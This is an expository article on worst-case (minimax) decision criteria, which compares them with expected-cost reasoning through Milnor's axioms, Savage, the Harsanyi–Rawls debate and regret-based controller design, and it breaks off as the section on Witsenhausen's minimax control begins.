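# Worst-case criteria for decisions under uncertainty: Witsenhausen's minimax control and Heger's risk-averse reinforcement learning

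## Average cost, worst-case cost and what each needs to know

A worst-case criterion, usually called the minimax criterion in decision theory, ranks options under uncertainty by the worst result each allows. The more familiar expected-cost criterion ranks them by their average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. The two criteria agree on many problems, but they tend to disagree when one option nearly always has a low cost but on rare occasions a disastrous one, while another has a moderately high cost every time.

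Hans Witsenhausen and Matthias Heger, working nearly thirty years apart, applied the worst-case criterion to machines that must act repeatedly. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966), Witsenhausen, an electrical engineer, proposed judging a controller by the highest cost that could result from any disturbance within given bounds, such as a gust of wind, and looking for the controller with the lowest such cost. Heger, a researcher at the University of Bremen, proposed the same criterion for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. His *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) gave a learning rule, Q̂-learning, that finds policies with the lowest worst-case cost.

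### A single decision

Suppose that the owner of a house must decide whether to pay for a boiler service before the winter. Paying for the service and skipping it are the two *actions*. Whatever settles the result and lies outside the owner's control makes up the *state of the world*. Here there are two states: in one a neglected boiler would survive the winter, and in the other it would fail. Each combination of an action and a state has a *cost*, a number that measures how bad the result is. (Much of the literature uses rewards or payoffs instead. A reward is a negative cost, so those authors maximise where an author who writes in costs minimises.)

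Option A, servicing the boiler, costs 10 in either state. Option B, skipping the service, costs 0 if the boiler survives (probability 0.99) and 100 if it fails (probability 0.01).

Write $c(a,\omega)$ for the cost of action $a$ in state $\omega$, and $p(\omega)$ for the probability of that state. The expected-cost criterion picks the action that achieves

$$\min_a \; \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, c(a,\omega).$$

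This is expected-utility maximisation, the standard rule of decision theory, with utility equal to minus cost. The minimax criterion picks the action that achieves

$$\min_a \; \max_{\omega:\, p(\omega)>0} c(a,\omega),$$

that is, the action whose largest possible cost is smallest. Authors who write in payoffs call the same rule maximin, and a relative of it, minimax regret, applies the same operation to the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

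Option A's expected cost and worst-case cost are both 10. Option B's expected cost is $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and its worst-case cost is 100. An owner who follows the expected-cost criterion skips the service, since 1 is less than 10. An owner who follows the minimax criterion pays for it, since 10 is less than 100.

If the probability of failure is $p$ instead of 0.01, B's expected cost is $100p$, and the expected-cost criterion switches from A to B when $p$ falls below 0.1. B's worst cost stays at 100 unless $p$ is exactly zero.

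| Probability of failure | Expected cost of B | Worst cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the minimax criterion, a boiler with a one-in-a-million chance of failure is therefore equivalent to one that fails every other winter. The jump in the last row comes from leaving probabilities out of the calculation, which depends only on whether each state can occur at all.

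To apply the expected-cost criterion, the owner needs a probability for every state and costs on a scale where the sizes of the differences are meaningful. To apply the minimax criterion to a single decision, the owner needs only the order of the costs. Suppose every cost in the example is squared, which leaves their order unchanged. A now costs 100 and B costs 0 or 10,000. B's expected cost is also 100, so the clear preference for B becomes a tie, while the minimax choice is still A.

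The minimax criterion requires a correct list of the possible states, though not their exact probabilities, and a small change to the list can reverse the decision. Suppose the owner learns that even a serviced boiler has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. In that state the owner would pay for both the service and the repair, 110 in all. A's expected cost rises from 10 to 10.0001, too little to change a decision based on expected cost. But its worst cost rises from 10 to 110, which is more than B's 100, so the minimax choice is now B, skipping the service.

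### Risk and uncertainty

An insurer with records of many thousands of similar boilers could get the figure of 0.01 from those records. The owner of an experimental heating system, one of three in existence, has no such records and could only guess. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used *risk* for situations where the chances can be measured, either by calculation or from statistics, and *uncertainty* for situations where they cannot. Economists still use these terms. Knight thought the chances usually cannot be measured because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to assemble a group of similar cases and count.

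Knight said that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all, because cases can be grouped. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 unserviced boilers that fail independently, each with probability 0.01. The insurer should expect about 100 failures, and in roughly 95 winters out of 100 the number will be between 80 and 120. In those winters the bill will be between 8,000 and 12,000, compared with 100,000 for servicing every boiler. B's expected cost of 1 per boiler is therefore close to what the insurer will actually pay. The insurer would pay the worst cost of 100 per boiler only if all 10,000 failed in the same winter.

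A single owner has only one boiler. Knight thought that when only an individual case is at issue, it makes no practical difference whether the chances are measurable, because people turn their opinions into something like a probability anyway and act on it. He also doubted that a sensible person treats any one decision as wholly isolated, but he allowed an exception for a decision on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. This exception is relevant to worst-case reasoning. A long run of later decisions can make up for a repair bill of 100, but there may be no later decisions after a ruinous loss, and then the average over many repetitions describes something the person will never experience.

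Under risk, both criteria are available. Under uncertainty in Knight's sense the expected-cost formula has a gap in it until somebody supplies the missing $p(\omega)$, whereas the minimax formula still works if the decision-maker can name the set $\Omega$ of possible states and take the maximum over that:

$$\min_a \; \max_{\omega \in \Omega} c(a,\omega).$$

Part of control theory starts from this kind of information. For instance, *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) treats systems whose uncertain quantities are known only to belong to given sets, with no probabilities attached. This is called set-membership uncertainty. But a decision-maker who knows all the probabilities can still choose by the worst case, and Heger's proposal concerns decision problems in which the outcomes do have probabilities,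 so the distinction between minimax and expected cost is not the same as the distinction between uncertainty and risk.

### Decisions in sequence

The boiler needs a decision every year, and one year's result may affect the next year's choice. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. "State" has a narrower meaning here than it had above. In an MDP it is the present condition of the system, which the decision-maker can see before acting in the basic version of the model.

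In the boiler example, let the state be last winter's result, either "no trouble" or "failed and repaired". The actions are still to service or to skip. Servicing the boiler costs 10 and guarantees that the next state is "no trouble". If the owner skips, the boiler survives with probability 0.99 at no cost and fails with probability 0.01 at a cost of 100, whatever happened last winter.

A *policy*, which control engineers call a control law, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or more generally to each history. "Never service" and "service only in the year after a failure" are both policies. The decision-maker now compares whole policies, because whether it is better to skip service this year can depend on what the owner would do next year.

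Comparing policies means adding up costs over time, and over an endless future the sums may be infinite. *Discounting* is the usual remedy. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a cost that falls $t$ years from now to $\gamma^t$ times its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a repair bill of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives next year and as about 35 if it arrives in ten years. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, the total discounted cost is $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, and the expected-cost criterion asks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

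$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that can happen under $\pi$. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective risk-neutral, because the spread of the total around its average plays no part in it. Most work in reinforcement learning takes the minimiser of expected discounted cost to be the optimal policy, and Heger wrote his paper against that habit, warning that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a guide to decisions.

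The minimax criterion replaces the average by a maximum over histories:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \sup_{h \in H_\pi} \; \sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t(h).$$

Here $H_\pi$ is the set of all sequences of states and actions that have non-zero probability under $\pi$, and "sup" is the maximum cost, or the limit that the costs approach if no single sequence attains it. The formula follows Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that this objective depends only on whether each sequence's probability is zero or non-zero. For an endless future, they take the limit of the $N$-step problem as $N$ grows. The counterpart for systems with bounded disturbances is the *guaranteed performance* of a control law, which Witsenhausen (1968) defines in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* as the law's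 maximum cost over all disturbances the model allows.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start after a winter without trouble, three policies for the boiler compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Worst discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Service every year | 100 | 100 |
| Service only in the year after a failure | 10.8 | 574 |
| Never service | 10 | 1,000 |

The ranking by expected cost is the reverse of the ranking by worst cost. The last row also shows how misfortunes add up in a worst-case calculation over many steps. An owner who never services the boiler reaches a cost of 1,000 only if it fails every winter forever. Coraluppi and Marcus give a bound on how far ahead one has to plan so that later costs change the total by no more than a chosen tolerance. For costs of at most 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the bound is 66 years. The probability that an unserviced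 boiler fails in each of 66 successive winters is $0.01^{66}$, or $10^{-132}$, but the minimax criterion still counts that sequence in full because its probability is not zero.

### Worst outcome and worst model

The discussion so far has assumed a single model, with the probability of failure either given or left out. In practice the model itself may be uncertain, so García and Fernández separate worst-case criteria for *inherent uncertainty*, the randomness of the system, from those for *parameter uncertainty*, ignorance of the numbers in the model. The worst outcome is the highest-cost result that has non-zero probability under a known model. For option B, it is a cost of 100, however small the chance of failure. The worst model is the one in a set of candidate models that gives a policy its highest expected cost. If option B's chance of failure could be anything from 0.001 to 0.05, its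 worst model is the one with 0.05, where its expected cost is 5, still below option A's 10.

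## Arguments for and against choosing by the worst case

The minimax criterion requires a list of the possible states but not their probabilities. Other rules need equally little information, and by the early 1950s statisticians and economists were comparing four such rules. Much of the argument about worst-case reasoning grew out of that comparison.

### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

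The statistician Abraham Wald put the minimax criterion at the centre of his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is the amount by which its cost exceeds the lowest cost available in that state,

$$r(a,\omega) = c(a,\omega) - \min_{a'} c(a',\omega),$$

and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

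Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed to look at the best case as well as the worst. His rule picks the option with the lowest value of

$$H_\alpha(a) = \alpha \max_\omega c(a,\omega) + (1-\alpha)\min_\omega c(a,\omega),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the minimax criterion. The blog essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to a three-page note of February 1951, and explains that Hurwicz meant it for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities.

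The oldest of the four, which goes back to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all states as equally likely when no probabilities are available, and then minimises the average cost.

A table with two options and two states is enough to set the rules against each other.

| Option | Cost in state 1 | Cost in state 2 | Worst cost | Largest regret | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
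| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The minimax criterion picks A, because its worst case is 10 and B's is 12. Minimax regret picks B, because A is 10 worse than B in state 1, while B is only 2 worse than A in state 2. Weighting the states equally also favours B, with an average of 6 against 10. Hurwicz's rule gives A a score of 10 and B a score of $12\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the worst case, so it picks B unless $\alpha$ is above 5/6.

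### Three reversals

Each rule has an awkward feature that appears when the table changes in a way that seems irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

Suppose a third option, C, becomes available, with costs of 40 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The lowest cost in state 2 is now 0 instead of 10. A's regret there rises from 0 to 10, and B's from 2 to 12. The largest regrets are 10 for A, 12 for B and 40 for C, so minimax regret now picks A. Nobody is going to choose C, but its presence has reversed the choice between the other two. (A new option can sometimes be informative. A shop that starts to sell flood barriers gives its customers a reason to think about floods. Here nothing about the states has changed.)

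If C is removed and a surcharge of 5 is added to every cost in state 1, A costs 15 or 10 and B costs 5 or 12. The surcharge is the same for both options, but A's worst cost is now 15 and B's is still 12, so the minimax choice switches to B.

The last reversal comes from describing state 2 of the original table in more detail. If state 1 is "the part arrives this week" and state 2 is "the part arrives next week", next week can be divided into six working days. A still costs 10 and B still costs 12 on each of them. With seven equally likely states, A's average is still 10, while B's is $6 \times 12 / 7 \approx 10.3$, so A is now the choice under equal weights.

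| Table | Minimax | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | B |
| Option C added | A | A | B |
| 5 added to every cost in state 1 | B | B | B |
| State 2 split into six | A | B | A |

Hurwicz's rule gives the same answers as the minimax criterion when $\alpha$ is above 5/6. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 5/6, it selects B in all four tables, although with other costs a surcharge can reverse its choice too. A decision-maker who worries about only one of these changes can therefore find a rule that is unaffected by it, but finding a rule that is unaffected by any of the three is difficult.

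### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor showed that there is no such rule, given a few other conditions that hardly anyone wants to give up. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum published in a collected volume in 1954, studies the rules through the axioms they satisfy. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) lists most of these axioms and summarises his proofs. All four rules satisfy *ordering* (the ranking is complete and has no cycles), *symmetry* (the labels of the options and states make no difference), *domination* (an option with a lower cost in every state is better) and *continuity* (the ranking does not jump when costs change by vanishingly small amounts). They differ on the other axioms.

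| Axiom | Minimax | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, $\alpha<1$ | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: a new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Column linearity: adding a constant to all costs in one state changes nothing | no | yes | no | yes |
| Column duplication: splitting a state into identical states changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
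| Convexity: tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first three rows list the three reversals. The following example, with four options and their costs in three states, shows why no rule can have "yes" in all three rows.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 1 |

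When only W and X are compared, states 2 and 3 are duplicates. Merging them leaves costs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally good by symmetry. For X and Y, column linearity allows 1 to be subtracted from both costs in state 3, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). States 1 and 3 are now duplicates, and merging them gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), another tie. For Y and Z, subtracting 1 from both costs in states 1 and 3 and then merging states 1 and 2 gives the same tie. By row adjunction, the three ties still hold when all four options are available. Since the ranking has no cycles, W and Z must be equally good. But Z costs 1 more than W in every state, so W is better by domination.

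Anyone who accepts ordering, symmetry and domination must therefore give up at least one of the other three axioms. Minimax regret violates row adjunction, the minimax criterion violates column linearity, and giving every state equal weight violates column duplication.

Milnor also proved that, for certain lists of axioms, only one rule satisfies the whole list. In Puppe and Schlag's summary of his proof for the minimax criterion, the first of three steps uses row adjunction and symmetry to show that only the collection of costs matters, not which state each cost belongs to. The second shows that costs between the best and worst are irrelevant. Take the costs (0, 12, 12) and (12, 0, 0). Merging the last two states leaves (0, 12) and (12, 0), which tie. By the first step, (12, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0, 12), so (0, 12, 12) and (0, 0, 12) tie. An option such as (0, 7, 12) lies between them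 and must tie with both.

The last step uses convexity, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be at least as good as either. The options (0, 12, 12) and (12, 0, 12) are equally good, and a coin toss between them has expected costs of (6, 6, 12) in the three states. It cannot be better than they are, because its lowest cost is higher and its highest cost is the same, so it ties with them. Raising the lowest cost from 0 to 6 therefore makes no difference. Repeating the argument raises it to 9, then 10.5, and continuity extends the result to 12, so only the highest cost matters.

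Many readers may want to reject the second step. With a hundred states, it makes an option that costs 12 in ninety-nine of them and nothing in the other as good as an option that costs 12 in one and nothing in ninety-nine. Defenders of the axioms answer that a person in complete ignorance has no grounds for thinking that ninety-nine states are together more likely than one, since the number of states depends on how somebody chose to describe the world. Hurwicz had proved a version of this step by the end of 1951 and later published a tidier one with Kenneth Arrow. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* favors the approach but finds it too restrictive to look only at the best and worst cases, and observes that the axioms are close to inconsistency. They become inconsistent if domination is strengthened to say that an option is better when it never costs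 more and sometimes costs less.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses this inconsistency to defend Laplace's rule of equal weights. The most influential objection to the rule is that the division of the world into states is arbitrary, which the game theorist Ken Binmore considers fatal. Gustafsson's proof, restated in costs, uses the options (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two tie once the duplicate states are merged, and the last two tie because they differ only by a swap of states. So the first and third must tie, although the third never has a higher cost and has a lower one in state 2. A rule that is unaffected by splitting states must therefore violate one of the proof's other conditions. The minimax criterion violates the stronger form of domination, because (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) have the same worst cost. Gustafsson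 concludes that sensitivity to splitting is a problem for every plausible rule, not just Laplace's.

This seems right, but the minimax criterion's defect is the smaller of the two. When it violates strong domination, it treats two options as tied although one is plainly better, and a decision-maker can usually fix that by discarding dominated options first. In the example above, splitting a state changed the choice under equal weights from B to A. Gustafsson suggests counting two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. This would remove the arbitrariness, but he concedes that it would probably make the number of states explode.

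Milnor's proof also has a gap that matters in practice. Puppe and Schlag point out that the symmetry axiom has no effect unless the same costs can occur in different states. Suppose that a firm's possible costs are 24 and 25 in a recession, and 0, 5 and 15 in a boom. One plan costs 25 in a recession and 5 in a boom, and another costs 24 in a recession and 15 in a boom. The minimax criterion selects the second plan. A rule that ignored the recession and compared worst costs in the boom would select the first, and it would satisfy every axiom on Milnor's list for the minimax criterion. Puppe and Schlag close the gap by requiring the ranges of costs in different states to overlap and adding an axiom about mixing options with a fixed outcome.

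A decision-maker can learn from Milnor's results what each rule commits them to, but not which axiom to give up. Column linearity, which rules out the minimax criterion, is probably the easiest of the three to doubt. Puppe and Schlag think it has little intuitive appeal and replace it with a condition about risks that the decision-maker faces whatever they choose. Symmetry limits the analysis to cases of complete ignorance. The boiler's owner, who knows it has a 0.01 chance of failing, would not accept that the labels "fails" and "survives" can be swapped.

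### Savage's case for expected cost

A more ambitious argument tries to show that a consistent person is never in complete ignorance. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, starts from preferences among options and derives probabilities from them. He offers his premises more as a check on consistency, like logic, than as a description of how people behave. The main premises are as follows.

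1. Preferences form an ordering: any two options can be compared, and there are no cycles.
2. If two options have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
3. Learning which event has occurred does not change which of two consequences a person prefers.
4. If a person would rather bet on one event than on another, this does not change with the size of the prize.
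5. The person prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. If a person prefers one option to another, it is possible to divide the world into parts so small that changing the consequence on any one part, however drastically, leaves the preference as it was.

These premises imply that the person acts as if they had a probability for every event and minimised expected cost, with costs on a suitable scale. (A seventh, technical premise covers options with infinitely many consequences.) Pawitan and Lee (2021) write in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would then make no difference to how a rational person chooses.

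Minimax regret conflicts with the first premise if people apply it to two options at a time. Consider three options with costs (0, 2, 3), (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 0). The first beats the second because its largest regret is 2 and the second's is 3. By the same margin, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Savage wrote that finding such a cycle among his own preferences makes him uncomfortable in much the same way as when somebody points out a contradiction in his beliefs.

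The second premise comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle, except possibly ordering, that people accept so readily.

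The businessman's reasoning holds under the minimax criterion. If an option has the lower worst cost under a Republican and also under a Democrat, it has the lower worst cost overall. The criterion conflicts with the second premise only because a cost shared by two options can turn a preference into a tie. Suppose one option costs 5 in state 1, another costs 10 in state 1, and both cost $k$ in state 2. If $k$ is 0, the first option ranks higher. If $k$ is 20, the two options tie, because both have a worst cost of 20.

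The *leximin* rule breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst costs when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. With a fixed, finite list of states, leximin satisfies the second premise and is still a worst-case rule, though Gustafsson notes that it is sensitive to how states are split. This suggests that the sure-thing principle is not the main point of disagreement between expected cost and the worst case.

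The sixth premise is a better candidate. Suppose the boiler's owner prefers skipping the service to some other option, and skipping is then changed so that it leads to disaster in one small set of possible cases. According to the premise, if the set is small enough, the owner should still prefer to skip. Someone who follows the minimax criterion rejects this however small the set is, as long as they consider those cases possible. The previous boiler example violates the premise directly, because a one-in-a-million chance of failure counted as much as an even chance. So Savage's premises show that worst-case reasoning is inconsistent only to someone who already agrees that a sufficiently improbable disaster can be outweighed.

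People also reject the second premise for reasons unrelated to worst cases. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes Daniel Ellsberg's bets on coloured balls, in which many people make choices that violate the premise and also do not fit minimax, minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule.

### Harsanyi's job offer and Rawls's conditions

The economist John Harsanyi thought the agreement about improbable disasters was easy to get. His *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) criticizes the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it would choose by the worst case. They would therefore make the position of the worst-off group as good as possible.

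Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there at once, and the plane might crash.

| Choice | The plane would crash | The plane would not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | alive, with a poor job | alive, with a poor job |
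| Chicago job | dead | alive, with an excellent job |

The worst result of choosing Chicago is death and the worst result of choosing New York is a poor job, so the minimax criterion picks New York, however safe the flight is. Harsanyi found this absurd because it makes a person's conduct depend entirely on an unlikely event, regardless of how unlikely it is. Anyone who took the principle seriously could not even cross a street. Under the expected-cost criterion, the choice depends on the costs and the chance of a crash. Suppose that the poor job costs 10, the excellent one costs 0, death costs a million and the chance of a crash is one in ten million. The expected cost is then 0.1 for Chicago and 10 for New York, so the criterion picks Chicago.

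The example oddly leaves out the possibility that someone who stays in New York also dies the next day. Once the table includes it, both jobs have the same worst result and the minimax criterion no longer favors either. The criterion is still not much use for choosing a job, since it gives an absurd answer when the table lists the risk of death for only one job and no answer when it lists the risk for both.

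Rawls agreed that the rule is unsuitable for most choices. Following the economist William Fellner, he gave three conditions under which it makes sense.

1. The chooser has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about doing better than the minimum that the worst-case choice guarantees.
3. The other options have results that the chooser could hardly accept.

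The job offer fails at least the first two conditions, because there are good statistics on plane crashes and most people value an excellent job much more than a poor one. Rawls thought that the choice of a society's basic rules meets all three, since the choosers know nothing about their own prospects, a decent minimum would satisfy them, and the alternatives might include slavery or persecution.

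Harsanyi answered that the second and third conditions describe how much the chooser values different results, so an expected-cost calculation already takes them into account. Suppose the safe option costs 10, and another costs 9 normally but a million in a disaster. The expected-cost criterion picks the safe option as long as the chance of disaster is above about one in a million. The two criteria disagree only when the chance is lower, and it is then hard to see why the disaster should still determine the choice.

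Rawls's argument still has force because of its first condition. In the numerical example, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is below one in a million, and someone who distrusts their probability estimates can rarely say that it is. So if all three conditions hold, the safe option is sensible even when judged by expected cost, for nearly every probability anyone could seriously propose. This supports the minimax choice in a special class of problems, where the safe option is nearly as good as the gamble's best result, but it does not support the criterion as a general rule.

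Rawls later said that he meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi did not see why the scale of a decision should change which principle is rational. He seems to have been right on this point, since none of Rawls's three conditions depends on scale, and a patient's decision about an untested operation could also meet them.

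### Nature as an opponent, and the missing probabilities

Wald's mathematics came from the theory of two-person games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. In his version, the statistician chooses a procedure and "nature" chooses the state. The minimax criterion has a clear rationale against a human opponent, who profits from finding the state that is worst for the decision-maker, but nature gains nothing from the statistician's loss. Engineers raised this point early. Salmon (1967), in *Minimax Controller Design*, observed that a game requires rational strategies for both players, whereas a control problem requires only a controller.

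Wald considered the minimax criterion reasonable even without assuming a hostile nature, when no probability distribution over the states exists or the experimenter does not know it. In the game, if the decision-maker may randomise, a minimax choice also minimises expected cost under the *least favourable* distribution, the one that makes the lowest achievable expected cost as high as possible. In the original table, choosing A amounts to treating state 2 as having probability at least 5/6.

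This interpretation is flawed because the distribution depends on the costs. A surcharge of 20 on every cost in state 1 makes A cost 30 or 10 and B cost 20 or 12. The minimax choice is then B, and the least favourable distribution gives state 1 a probability of 1. The surcharge is not evidence about which state will occur, so the distribution cannot be what the decision-maker believes. The minimax criterion makes more sense as a demand for a guarantee. Whoever chooses A in the original table can promise that the cost will not exceed 10, whatever anyone thinks about the probabilities.

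That is useful when a decision has to satisfy people who disagree, or when nobody can defend a particular probability. Savage's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it derives probabilities from a complete set of consistent preferences. The owner of an experimental heating system may not have settled preferences, and two owners could both be consistent while using probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1. Equal weights give a probability, but the split into six days showed that it can depend on how the states are described. An intermediate approach is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one and guard against the worst model in the set. The worst-case guarantee covers only the states on the list, so a forgotten state can break a guarantee of 10 as easily as it can make a probability estimate wrong.

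### How control engineers used regret

Engineers who objected to the minimax criterion usually said it was too pessimistic. Salmon, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, wanted to design controllers for systems with uncertain parameters, such as an aircraft that burns off fuel and flies at different altitudes. He saw a practical advantage in worst-case design, because a given controller's highest cost usually occurs at a few parameter values, whereas its average cost depends on all of them. To deal with the pessimism, he generalised an idea of Rohrer and Sobral, who had proposed minimising the largest *relative* deviation from the best achievable performance.

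Let $J(c,v)$ be the cost of controller $c$ when the unknown parameter is $v$, and let $J^0(v)$ be the lowest cost that any controller could achieve if it knew $v$. Salmon's "performance-sensitivity" is a measure of the gap between them, for instance

$$S(c,v) = J(c,v) - J^0(v) \quad\text{or}\quad S(c,v) = \frac{J(c,v)-J^0(v)}{J^0(v)},$$

and he looked for the controller whose largest $S$ is smallest. The first version is Savage's regret with controllers as options and parameter values as states.

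One of his examples is a moving object with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and an unknown drag coefficient $v$ between 0 and 2. It starts at rest at a distance of 1 from its target. The controller applies a force $u$, and the equations are

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -v x_2 + u, \qquad J = \int_0^\infty (x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u^2)\,dt.$$

The force must have the form $u = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2$, with fixed numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the drag were known, the lowest cost would be $\sqrt{3+v^2}$. This cost is highest at $v=2$, and the minimax-cost controller is the optimal controller for that value, with $(c_1, c_2) = (-1.00, -0.65)$. Minimising the largest relative regret gives $(-1.20, -1.79)$. These settings lead to the following costs.

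| Drag $v$ | Lowest possible cost | Minimax-cost controller | Minimax-regret controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.65 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

Salmon found that the minimax-regret controller stays within 1.9 per cent of the optimum at every value of $v$ without measuring the drag, although it is not optimal for any value of $v$. The minimax-cost controller has a cost less than 2 per cent lower at the highest drag, but its cost is about 50 per cent above the optimum when there is no drag. The example is small and favours regret, and Salmon did not claim that regret is always the better choice. In another of his problems, controlling the positions of vehicles in a string, he thought the worst performance was what mattered.

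Option C caused the reversal by lowering the best available cost in state 2, which changed the regrets. Engineers can also avoid this problem by using Salmon's benchmark, the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the parameter, because adding another design to the shortlist does not change it. The choice of benchmark still affects the result. *Design of Minimax Output Feedback Controller for System with Parameter Uncertainty* (Basuthakur and Knapp, 1972) sets out two versions of regret for controllers that can measure only part of the system's state. One compares the controller with an ideal one that knows the parameters and sees the whole state, and the other with one that knows the parameters but has the same limited measurements.

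Basuthakur and Knapp gave two reasons why plain minimax designs turn out pessimistic. Actual conditions may be less unfavorable than the design assumes, and the controller may be tuned to reduce costs in conditions where they would be high even with perfect knowledge. Regret addresses the second problem by subtracting the cost that would remain even with perfect knowledge. In a numerical example with one uncertain parameter and one adjustable gain, they found that the minimax and regret-based designs performed almost identically when the parameter varied little, and that the regret-based design was better when it varied a lot. For particular parameter values, a controller designed for the expected conditions could still be better than either.

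Another response to the charge of pessimism was closer to Hurwicz's. In *Segment Method for the Control of Systems in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Medanic and Chen (1969) described each controller by the interval between its lowest and highest cost, and chose the one with the smallest sum of the squares of the two ends. In one of their examples, with disturbances of limited size, this raised the highest cost by 0.8 per cent compared with the minimax design and reduced the lowest by about 10 per cent. A controller can therefore sometimes do better in good conditions while doing almost no worse in bad ones. But the result doesn't show how often the good conditions occur, or how the costs in the middle of the interval compare.

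Later work applied regret to disturbances that change at every moment, instead of to a few unknown parameters. Gautam Goel and Babak Hassibi, in *Regret-Optimal Control in Dynamic Environments* (2020), compare a controller with a clairvoyant one that knows all future disturbances. For a linear system and a disturbance sequence $w$, they minimise the largest value of

$$\frac{J(K,w) - J^*(w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

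where $K$ is the controller, $J^*(w)$ is the clairvoyant cost and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the total energy of the disturbance. They show how to convert this into a standard worst-case control problem, so that existing methods can solve it. In their simulations the resulting controller performed between a design for random disturbances and a design for the worst disturbance, in both kinds of conditions.

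Naman Agarwal and colleagues, in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019), compare a controller that adjusts itself as it runs with a weaker benchmark, the best fixed controller in a given class, chosen in hindsight. For known linear systems with bounded disturbances, the total excess cost over $T$ steps grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary picks the disturbances. The bound applies only to the excess, so the cost itself can still be high if every controller in the class does badly.

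## Witsenhausen's minimax control

In Salmon's example, the drag coefficient was unknown but constant, and the controller had only two numbers to set. Controlling a rocket as it climbs through gusty air is harder, because the wind keeps changing and the control system can react to what the wind has done so far. Witsenhausen studied problems of this kind in his 1966 thesis, which NASA funded and catalogued under both "decision theory" and "control system".

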